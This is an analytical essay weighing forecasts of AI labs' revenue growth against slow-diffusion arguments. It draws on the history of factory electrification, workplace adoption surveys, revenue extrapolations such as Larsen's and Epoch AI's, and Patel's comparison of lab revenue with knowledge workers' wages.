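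Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slow transformation instead. Revenue could keep rising for decades as one industry after another reorganizes, and eventually pass a trillion dollars. The economist Tyler Cowen also expects AI's effects to come slowly. According to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), a summary of one of his talks, AI would raise economic growth only from about 2% a year to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. That increase would pass the electricity test but none of the more demanding growth tests.

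Others think AI is a bubble, meaning that investors have paid far more than the business will ever earn. The writer Cory Doctorow took this position in a speech published in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. A bubble can form around a technology that lasts, as happened with railways and the internet. A crash in AI shares would therefore not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not shrink into a niche the way cryptocurrency did. High sales do not refute the bubble view either, because investors could still lose money.

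### Factories and the electric motor

The main historical evidence for slow diffusion (the spread of an existing technology through firms and households) comes from American factories. In the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel usually powered a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983), every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

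Manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine and left everything else unchanged. The owners of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they gave each machine its own motor, which was called unit drive.

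Unit drive let engineers arrange machines in the order of the work. Factories could be lighter, single-story buildings because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, and managers could alter one department without stopping the others. But the full benefit often required a new building. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that replacing a factory that still worked was usually unprofitable. Electricity also stayed relatively expensive until regional power companies cut prices during the First World War.

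The table shows how long the change took. Devine gives the total power capacity of American factories and the motor figures for 1889 and 1929. David (1990) gives motors' share of that capacity for 1899, and David and Wright give the share for 1919. The motor capacities for 1899 and later are those shares multiplied by the totals.

| Year | All factory drive (million horsepower) | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Motors' share |
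|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5.8 | 0.015 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 9.9 | Just under 0.5 | Just under 5% |
| 1919 | 29.4 | About 15 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 43.2 | About 34 | 78% |

Motor capacity grew by about 40% a year in the 1890s, just under 20% a year over the next two decades and 9% a year in the 1920s, slowing as growth does along an S-curve. Even in the 1890s, it grew far more slowly than the AI labs' revenue has grown.

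Productivity took longer still to pick up. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Paul David, trying to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s, remarked that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

Between 1899 and 1919, factories' electric motor capacity grew thirtyfold, but their productivity hardly improved. Firms that sold motors and electricity could increase their sales for decades before their customers became much more productive. AI revenue could likewise grow quickly long before AI has any large effect on the economy.

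David and Wright credit the surge in the 1920s to the end of mass immigration from Europe as well as to electricity. Industrial wages rose 50% to 70% faster than prices in a decade, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept their workers longer. Electrification and these changes in employment reinforced each other.

Newer research also suggests that early adopters of electricity gained more than previously thought. Will Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* uses records of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and finds that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Many owners still held back, and the paper points to a shortage of finance and infrastructure as reasons. If those were the main obstacles, electricity is a weaker guide to AI, because an office that already has computers can start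 using Claude without new infrastructure or a loan.

### The argument and its replies

The case for slow growth in AI revenue rests on four premises:

1. AI changes the economy when people use it, not when a lab trains a better model.
2. Using it well requires changes to jobs, organizations and rules, which still take about as long as they used to.
3. Better AI cannot remove most of these obstacles, because they lie outside the technology.
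4. Spending on AI will keep pace with its spread through the economy.

AI research is the main exception to the need for outside users, because a lab can use its own models to build better ones without waiting for a hospital or a bank to change anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the better models would still have to go through the later stages before they affected the rest of the economy.

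Critics answer that AI can spread faster than electricity did because software needs no new wiring. A lab can release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, whereas each factory had to buy its own motors. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that "deployment is not diffusion". In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access "probably made diffusion slightly faster".

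Evidence from workplaces suggests that how a firm is organized matters. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared the United States with Europe and found that AI adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use it. Kristina McElheran, a University of Toronto professor who studies AI's effect on productivity, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* that AI "isn't plug-and-play", particularly for established firms. MIT research that CBS also described found that manufacturers' productivity fell at first when they adopted AI.

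A better reply is that AI can help install itself. A coding agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old database, read the manuals and answer employees' questions, whereas people had to redesign factories themselves to use electric motors. Entrepreneurs can also start firms designed around AI and take customers from slower rivals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI able to work like a human employee would spread very quickly, so slow adoption is mainly a sign that current AI lacks the needed abilities.

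Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not causing the delay. Legal services, for instance, are so competitive that if AI makes lawyers more productive, each side may do more work against the other. They also noted in 2025 that OpenAI was sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. AI can probably greatly shorten the technical part of installation. It can do much less about a licensing board or a law on medical liability, so this argument is stronger for software and office work than for medicine.

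Even if AI takes decades to spread, the early stage of its diffusion may be unlike that of any earlier technology. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is not normal technology* that gradual early effects would not prove that AI resembles past technologies. But oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on the narrower question of whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035.

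### How fast people are adopting AI

The most detailed American figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the results, estimates that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took.

This comparison counts even occasional users of generative AI. The survey asks employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a page in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's economic database. Someone who occasionally drafts an email with ChatGPT and a programmer who runs several agents all day can both answer yes. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that in late 2024, 27% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous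 week, but only 10% used it every workday.

Other surveys give higher totals, perhaps because they cover all kinds of AI. The polling firm Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI at work in the second quarter of 2026 and 15% used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*. CBS reported that the Census Bureau's figure was about 55%.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the computer comparison in 2025, partly because a computer cost far more than a chatbot and partly because it didn't account for hours of use. Generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours in August 2024, but the share was 5.3% by August 2026. Electric motors took about 16 years to reach almost 5% of factory power, while generative AI reached 5% of work hours less than four years after ChatGPT's release. AI clearly started fast, although the two measures differ, since a motor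 ran its machine continuously and an hour with AI may include only a few questions.

Since then it has spread much more slowly than revenue has grown. The table compares the survey results with the labs' combined run rate. The earlier survey figures come from SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. The 2025 figure for time saved covers the third quarter and comes from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

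| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 44.6% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 37.4% | 40.5% |
| Work hours saved | – | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Labs' combined run rate | – | $18 billion | About $105 billion |

The survey results fluctuate. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of workers said they used generative AI in May 2026, almost five points more than in August. Comparing the same month each year avoids any seasonal pattern but not sampling error.

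Even so, the labs' revenue rose almost sixfold in a year, while the share of workers using AI rose by only about a twelfth and reported time savings by about a fifth. New American users cannot explain much of the revenue growth. The labs also sell abroad, and a survey of workers may miss tasks that software agents do unattended, but most of the growth must have come from each customer spending more.

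This counts against the premise that spending keeps pace with AI's spread. A defender of the premise could argue that programmers and other early adopters are still finding uses for AI, and that their spending will level off before other workers catch up. Other workers certainly have room to catch up. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, which has the same title (2026), more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Alternatively, spending per customer may keep rising as models learn to do longer and more valuable tasks, in which case revenue could grow for years with few new users.

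### The 2026 restatement

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three launched a research organization called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome all obstacles and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They call AI a transformative technology, but still expect human and organizational change to limit its effects more than AI's abilities do.

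Proponents of this view now concede more about AI's abilities. The 2025 essay accepted that AI would probably keep improving but listed reasons why research might slow down. The guide that followed said the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly" and put measuring progress toward self-improvement first on their research agenda.

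Narayanan had made a larger concession in July 2026. In 2025, he and Kapoor said their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. A year later, he said it holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, which self-improvement might cause. He still denies that any lab achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If the gap lasts, it could limit revenue. Programming has driven much of the labs' recent growth, and its results are unusually easy to check because programmers can run the code. Sales might then level off in software before they grow quickly in management or law.

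In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that the world in 2027 would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". That may prove right for most people, since the AI labs' sales are still only about a thousandth of world output. But it is a poor description of the labs, whose combined revenue run rate grew about twentyfold between the end of 2024 and late 2026.

Policy also partly determines how fast AI can spread. Kapoor and colleagues ask, for example, whether computer simulations could speed up drug testing, and they criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If governments adopted such reforms, AI could spread faster than electricity did, even without better models.

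## The view that revenue will keep multiplying into the trillions

The obstacles slowing AI adoption in hospitals and banks have not yet slowed the labs' sales. Their combined revenue has at least tripled every year since the start of 2024, and some forecasters ask what would happen if that growth continued. If revenue tripled each year from late 2026, it would pass $1 trillion in 2028 and $10 trillion in 2030, long before most industries had finished reorganizing around AI.

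The obvious weakness of revenue extrapolation is that earlier technology booms all leveled off. Even the people who use it rarely rely on it alone. It appeals to them partly because they can compare the result with the size of the world economy.

### Larsen's argument

In early 2026, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, posted a short argument that goes from Anthropic's sales to a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI:

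1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at that rate.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. AGI will therefore arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion on this trend, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

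Larsen defines AGI as AI so important to AI research that taking it away would slow the research more than taking away the humans. He thinks the argument works about equally well for other reasonable definitions.

Larsen set the bottom of the revenue range at $100 billion because AGI seemed unlikely to arrive during 2026. For the top, he reasoned that if one company earned the equivalent of 10% of world output, the whole AI industry would probably earn 50% to 100% of world output, which would be hard to imagine without AGI. His assumption that the industry would earn five to ten times as much as one company looks high. Anthropic had about a third of the generative AI market in August 2026. If a company with $10 trillion in revenue had the same share, the industry would earn about $30 trillion, or a quarter of world output.

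Larsen trusts the revenue range more than the growth rate. He prefers revenue to test scores or computing power as a threshold because it is closer to AI's effects in the real world. The range is very wide, but a company growing tenfold a year would cross it in two years, so mistakes about the threshold hardly change the forecast date. One critic thought $100 billion was far too low and suggested at least $1 trillion, which would move the earliest date by only a year.

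Mistakes about growth matter much more. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026. It would reach $10 trillion in early 2031 if it tripled every year, or in 2038 if it grew by 50% a year. Larsen himself called the growth premise dubious. He expected growth to slow but did not know when, and he could imagine it continuing until AGI. One person pointed out in reply that Anthropic's computing capacity was growing much more slowly than tenfold a year, so the company would have to earn more and more from each chip.

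So far, Anthropic has beaten Larsen's trend of tenfold annual growth, which would have taken its run rate from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $61 billion by the end of October. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 as $190 billion to $200 billion, about a twentieth of what the trend would bring in that year.

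### Choosing a trend

Any extrapolation depends on whose sales are used and over what period. Anthropic's sales are growing faster than Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined, but any growth that comes from taking OpenAI's customers must stop once Anthropic has taken them all.

The choice of period can matter even more. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) converts this to about 8,000% a year, or roughly 80-fold growth, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) puts it at 8,400%. At 80-fold annual growth, Anthropic's run rate would have reached about $350 billion by the end of October, more than four times the real figure.

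The table extends Anthropic's run rate from $81 billion at the end of October 2026, using its growth in four different periods.

| Period | Growth in that period | Same pace for a full year | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Ninefold | Ninefold | Early 2029 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Threefold | 81-fold | Late 2027 |
| August to October 2026 | 25% | 2.4-fold | Spring 2032 |
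| October 2026 | 14% | 4.9-fold | Late 2029 |

All four rows describe Anthropic within two years, yet their dates are more than four years apart. A longer period is less sensitive to a single successful product, but it gives more weight to the years when the company was tiny and could multiply its sales by signing a few large customers.

### Whether the argument is circular

One critic said Larsen assumes that Anthropic's sales will reach a level that requires AGI and then concludes that AGI is coming. The critic compared this to reasoning about a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks. If the trend continues, the puppy will soon be bigger than Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books, and since only a mutant could grow that big, the puppy must be a mutant.

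A defender replied that people have watched many puppies stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything that humans do in the economy. The critic accepted this difference but objected that if sales can reach $10 trillion only with AGI, any reason to expect those sales must already be a reason to expect AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will also expect the revenue trend to break, so extending the trend gives that person no new reason to reconsider. Another defender answered that the argument uses revenue to measure how fast AI is improving, and that it looks circular only because of the word "AGI".

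The critic is right about future sales, which nobody has observed. Past sales are real evidence, though, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how they could count. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029. Suppose this person also thought that a ninefold rise in Anthropic's run rate by October was three times as likely if AGI was that close as if it was not. After seeing the rise, the person should move to 25%:

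(0.10 × 3) ÷ (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.25

The result depends heavily on the factor of three, which is invented here and would be disputed. In a reply to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Yarrow Bouchard argued that revenue growth is also compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow AI that is useful but will not lead to AGI soon. Someone who finds those explanations just as good would use a factor close to one and hardly change their estimate.

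### What $10 trillion in sales would require

Larsen's critics also questioned whether enormous revenue would require AGI. A defender of the argument said that to earn $10 trillion a year, Anthropic would have to sell Claude to almost every part of the economy. If Claude still lacked some major human skill, Anthropic couldn't sell it to the industries that needed that skill, and revenue would fall short of $10 trillion.

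An AI company could earn trillions from office and professional work alone, without doing any skilled manual work. Anthropic's prospectus values the work that the world's "knowledge workers" did in 2025 at about $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so revenue of $10 trillion would be a quarter of that. To earn that much, an AI company would need to do either a large share of the work at close to human prices or nearly all of it at a steep discount.

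Another critic could imagine AI not much better than today's earning $10 trillion after another decade of spreading through the economy. The defender agreed and proposed limiting the argument to the next few years. If Anthropic or OpenAI reached $10 trillion in revenue by 2029, AI that could directly replace human professionals might explain it. Slightly better versions of current models could not, because firms would not have had time to build the necessary products and transform their industries.

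This version is more convincing, and it relies on the same evidence of slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor use to argue for gradual change. The longer firms usually take to adopt a technology, the more surprising it would be for sales to reach $10 trillion in a few years without a big jump in what AI can do. But this also makes the speed at which sales reach $10 trillion more informative than the level, as with the first trillion dollars.

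### Epoch AI's six-year calculation

In August 2026, You and Bye of Epoch AI made a milder version of the argument that gives no date for AGI. They calculated that if the two labs' combined revenue keeps tripling every year, it will match the current size of the world economy in about six years. They say this is "not really a reasonable forecast", but they conclude from it that within six years, either revenue growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

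The calculation for any constant growth rate is:

years = log(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(1 + annual growth rate)

The table starts from $130 billion, the combined run rate in late 2026. Reaching $1 trillion, for example, would require revenue to grow about 7.7-fold. At 100% growth, revenue doubles every year, so this would take 2.9 years.

| Annual growth | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion | Years to $118 trillion (world output in 2025) |
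|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.1 | 19.5 | 30.5 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 10.7 | 16.8 |
| 100% | 2.9 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| 200% | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.2 |

All four rates are well below the pace of 2026, when combined revenue more than quadrupled in under a year. Even if the labs' accounting overstated the starting figure by a tenth, the dates would come only about a month later at 200% growth and less than six months later at 25%.

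But growth is unlikely to stay constant. In the natural path for a maturing industry that You and Bye describe, annual growth falls from 200% to 100%, then to 50%, and then to the 20% to 30% typical of today's technology giants. If each of the first three rates lasts one year and growth is 25% from then on, combined revenue goes from $130 billion to $390 billion, $780 billion and $1.17 trillion. It passes $1 trillion in 2029 but does not reach $10 trillion until about 2039. Revenue could therefore pass $1 trillion even if growth starts to slow sharply almost immediately. Reaching $10 trillion in the early 2030s would require several more years in which revenue at least doubled.

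The two outcomes that You and Bye describe can also both happen. If revenue triples every year for four more years, to about $10.5 trillion, and then stops growing, that would be both a slowdown and a very large change in the economy.

You and Bye think the outcome depends partly on whether growth comes from diffusion or from better models. Diffusion of a given product slows after a few years, but each major improvement could start a new S-curve, and several stacked S-curves can look like steady exponential growth. OpenAI earned only about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised its revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have started a similar burst in late 2025. If so, the trend will last only as long as the labs keep finding new abilities that customers will pay for, such as completing large projects or doing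 office work outside programming.

### Trends that cannot continue

Extending other trends at the same companies soon gives impossible results. In *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, Heninger (2025) collected figures on the labs' employees, capital and revenue and extended them "recklessly", as he put it. OpenAI had about 7,400 employees in 2025, and the number was doubling every year. The table extends that trend into later years.

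| Date | OpenAI employees on trend | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 26,000 | Google has 186,000 |
| July 2030 | 210,000 | Microsoft has 228,000 |
| July 2033 | 1.8 million | Walmart has 2.1 million |
| July 2047 | 32 billion | About four times the world's population |

The 2025 data don't show when this trend will break. The same growth rate produces a surprising but possible forecast for 2033 and an absurd one for 2047. A forecaster can rule out the 2047 forecast only with other information, in this case how many people there are.

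The money available to invest would run out sooner. By 2025, OpenAI had raised about $62 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and Elon Musk's xAI $22 billion, and these totals were growing 2.2-fold to 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, the three companies would have raised more than $800 trillion by July 2033, compared with total global wealth of about $500 trillion. Heninger concluded that the trend could last until then only if AI created most of the new wealth.

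Still, the trend could continue for some time before it eventually breaks. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, up roughly 170% in a year, according to Financial Express. That is slightly faster than the growth Heninger had measured. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus, which was also ahead of his trend.

Nobody knows the equivalent limit for revenue. Revenue can't exceed what customers can spend, but that amount would grow if AI made the economy much more productive. For the next few years, the limit depends more on how much work AI can do and what buyers will pay for it. People who expect revenue to reach the trillions disagree with their critics about both.

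### How revenue could sustain its own growth

An AI lab might get better at growing as it gets bigger. Better models bring in revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the lab uses the compute to build better models. AI can also speed up model development by doing some of the research.

Whether this loop keeps growth going depends on how much revenue each round of spending produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's revenue grows tenfold and it buys ten times as much compute. If the resulting models bring in only five times as much revenue, the lab can buy only five times as much compute in the next round. If the relationship between compute and revenue stays the same, revenue grows about threefold in that round and about twofold in the one after, so growth fades. If ten times the compute instead brought in twenty times the revenue, each round of growth would be larger than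 the last.

Better research methods can make up for a weak return. Forecasters use the term "effective compute" for the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the lab's methods use it. If researchers in the fading example also make their methods 2.7 times as efficient in each round, effective compute rises 27-fold instead of tenfold, which is just enough to raise revenue tenfold again. The case for sustained growth therefore relies heavily on research continuing to produce these gains, and on AI taking over more of that research as the gains become harder to find.

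Anthropic's accounts provide some evidence for each part of the loop. Financial Express reports that its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Better models probably explain much of this increase, but the figure would also rise if a firm extended a small trial to all its staff, even if Claude had not improved.

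Sales have also paid for most of Anthropic's compute so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports future spending commitments of about $901 billion, nearly all of it for compute and related infrastructure. About $452 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's run rate in October, so only further growth or new investors could cover it. The loop could also run in reverse if disappointing sales forced a lab to buy less compute and improve its models more slowly.

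Automated research is the least certain part. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. But writing code is only part of research. People may still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, and each experiment uses scarce compute however quickly Claude writes the program for it.

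Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its revenue growth could decline, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports. It also warns that using AI in its own research could advance its models' abilities faster than it can make them safe.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, has tried to connect revenue to automated research in a formal model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) first extrapolated industry revenue from about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gave this result some weight but preferred to forecast AI's abilities directly, arguing that revenue trends change often and that nobody knows what level of revenue would mark the arrival of AGI.

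Revenue came up again in August 2026, when the AI Futures Project used it as one of three ways to estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. The group defines this as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the revenue method, which has three steps.

The group first relates the leading lab's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points so far:

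future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

Next, the forecasters guess how much the leading lab will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives, and use the formula to find the corresponding score. Finally, a simulation estimates when AI will reach that score. In the simulation, progress can slow if data center construction slows, or speed up as AI takes over more research. In August, the index stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year.

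Suppose the threshold is $1 trillion. Anthropic's run rate, which was $65 billion in the summer of 2026, would have to grow about 15-fold to reach it. That would take 18 more points, or 14 months at the current pace. The forecasters expect growth to slow and assume that revenue is now growing only five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, revenue would reach the threshold in 18 months.

After the Automated Coder, the model has two stages. AI first acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until it can do all AI research without people. It then improves itself. Progress in this last stage speeds up if AI's ability to find new ideas grows faster than the difficulty of finding them, and gradually stops otherwise. The model treats the growth of compute as an input rather than calculating it from sales, so it includes automated research but leaves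 out the part of the loop in which companies use revenue to buy chips.

The AI Futures Project puts more trust in a different method, based on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up a lab's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that AI made them twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would mark the arrival of the Automated Coder. On those estimates, the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, putting the arrival in spring 2028. The third method extrapolates the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

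All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share a simulation of how fast AI improves. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

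The version from before August was very sensitive to its assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that it had 33 adjustable inputs, and that changing one of them could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That input controls whether each doubling in task length comes more easily than the last. The forecasters can get around this problem by adding revenue and uplift, but the revenue method also depends on a guess about how much a lab will be earning when it no longer needs human programmers.

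The forecasters also caution that a lab can raise its revenue by using more of its compute to serve customers or by charging higher margins, and that the relationship between test scores and sales may not stay exponential. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post added that sales could keep rising through wider adoption and generous financing even if AI's abilities stopped improving. Conversely, competition among several equally capable labs could force prices down as their models improved.

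The Automated Coder would also not be enough to produce trillions in sales. Software alone is unlikely to support $10 trillion a year, and an AI lab could stop employing programmers while its AI still made too many mistakes to run an accounts department unsupervised. The model's later stages assume that AI good enough to improve itself would soon learn most other kinds of mental work. If some of that work turned out to be much harder to learn than programming, revenue could level off well after the labs had automated their own coding.

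## The view that revenue is limited by what AI still cannot do

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the labs don't already earn trillions of dollars mainly because AI still can't do most office work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was cautious about the next few years but "explosively bullish" about the long term.

### The wage-bill test

Patel compares the labs' revenue with what employers pay for office and professional work:

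1. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
2. AI that could truly replace them would be easier to take on than a new employee.
3. Firms would therefore soon spend trillions of dollars a year on it.
4. The labs earn far less than that, so their models cannot yet replace knowledge workers.

The argument depends most on its second premise. Hiring people is risky because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and once one copy had done the job well, the company could run more copies. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who observes that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately and expects AGI to do the same. Patel therefore calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for models that lack the abilities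 most jobs require.

### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the most important ability AI still lacks is learning from experience at work. A biologist once told Patel that part of her job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next small task would require more training. A human assistant would learn both tasks from a few corrections.

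The labs instead try to teach models skills before deploying them. They pay other companies to create environments where models practice tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this would be pointless if models would soon be able to learn these skills on the job.

Current models also need far more practice than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while labs train their best models on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is at least 50,000 times as many. Models can get this much practice at programming because a lab can give a thousand copies of a model the same task and see which attempts work. But as Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a lab can't rerun a court case or an election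 a thousand times.

Today's agents partly make up for this by keeping notes, which software stores as text files and adds to the model's input when they seem relevant. However, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes Claude's memory system for routinely bringing up irrelevant notes.

In Patel's view, firms have to keep most of their staff until models can learn on the job. Once models can, billions of copies could do different jobs and pool what they learn, which no human workforce can do. In December 2025, he expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. He forecast that the labs would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but that reaching trillions would require further abilities that nobody had yet identified.

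Patel admits that he is changing his standard for AGI. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He takes the labs' modest revenue as evidence that his earlier idea of AGI was too narrow.

### The size of the gap

Patel wrote that the labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or too small by a factor of 10,000. To check this, the table compares wages with the labs' combined run rate, which was about $30 billion at the end of 2025 and $131 billion in late 2026. It uses three wage figures: a low reading of "tens of trillions", the estimate for knowledge work in Anthropic's prospectus, and the $50 trillion that Patel later gave for all human wages.

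| Annual wages | Wages ÷ revenue, end of 2025 | Orders of magnitude | Wages ÷ revenue, late 2026 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion | 667 | 2.8 | 153 | 2.2 |
| $40 trillion | 1,333 | 3.1 | 305 | 2.5 |
| $50 trillion | 1,667 | 3.2 | 382 | 2.6 |

The gap was therefore closer to three orders of magnitude when Patel wrote, and it is now about two and a half. A gap of four orders of magnitude would have required wages of $300 trillion, more than twice world output. With wages of $40 trillion, it would have required revenue of only $4 billion, which the labs passed during 2024. Revenue was still tiny compared with wages, so the mistake doesn't affect the logic of the argument, but it makes the gap look much harder to close than it was.

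### Other reasons revenue could be low

Even AI that could do a great deal of knowledge work might earn little if competition kept it cheap. Revenue from such work depends on three things:

revenue = wages for the work × share of the work AI does × AI's price as a share of those wages

If knowledge workers earn $40 trillion, the labs' $131 billion is about 0.33% of that. AI could be doing 3.3% of the work at a tenth of the human price, or 33% of it at a hundredth. Both cases would produce the same revenue, but AI would be much more capable in the second. Low prices explain less of the gap between the labs' revenue and workers' pay today than they might later, because the leading labs still charge well above the cost of the computing power they use to serve customers.

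However capable a worker is, a firm also needs to know how to supervise them, who is liable for their mistakes and what the law requires. Employers know this for their employees, but few firms have settled it for AI agents. The comparison with immigrants is weaker here than Byrnes suggests, since even a skilled foreign doctor usually needs a local license before treating patients.

Someone also has to turn a model's abilities into a product. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, took serious engineering to build. Without such tools, Patel might have concluded that the same models were useless for programming. Models may be capable of other kinds of work for which no one has yet built a similar product.

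The labs also lacked the computing capacity to earn trillions in 2025. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026, Patel guessed that a gigawatt of computing capacity could run about a million AI office workers. At $100,000 each, they would bring in $100 billion a year. His guest, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis (no relation), said that OpenAI had started 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with a little less, and that labs use about 40% of their capacity to serve customers. For the two labs together, this gives:

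4 gigawatts × 40% × $100 billion = $160 billion a year

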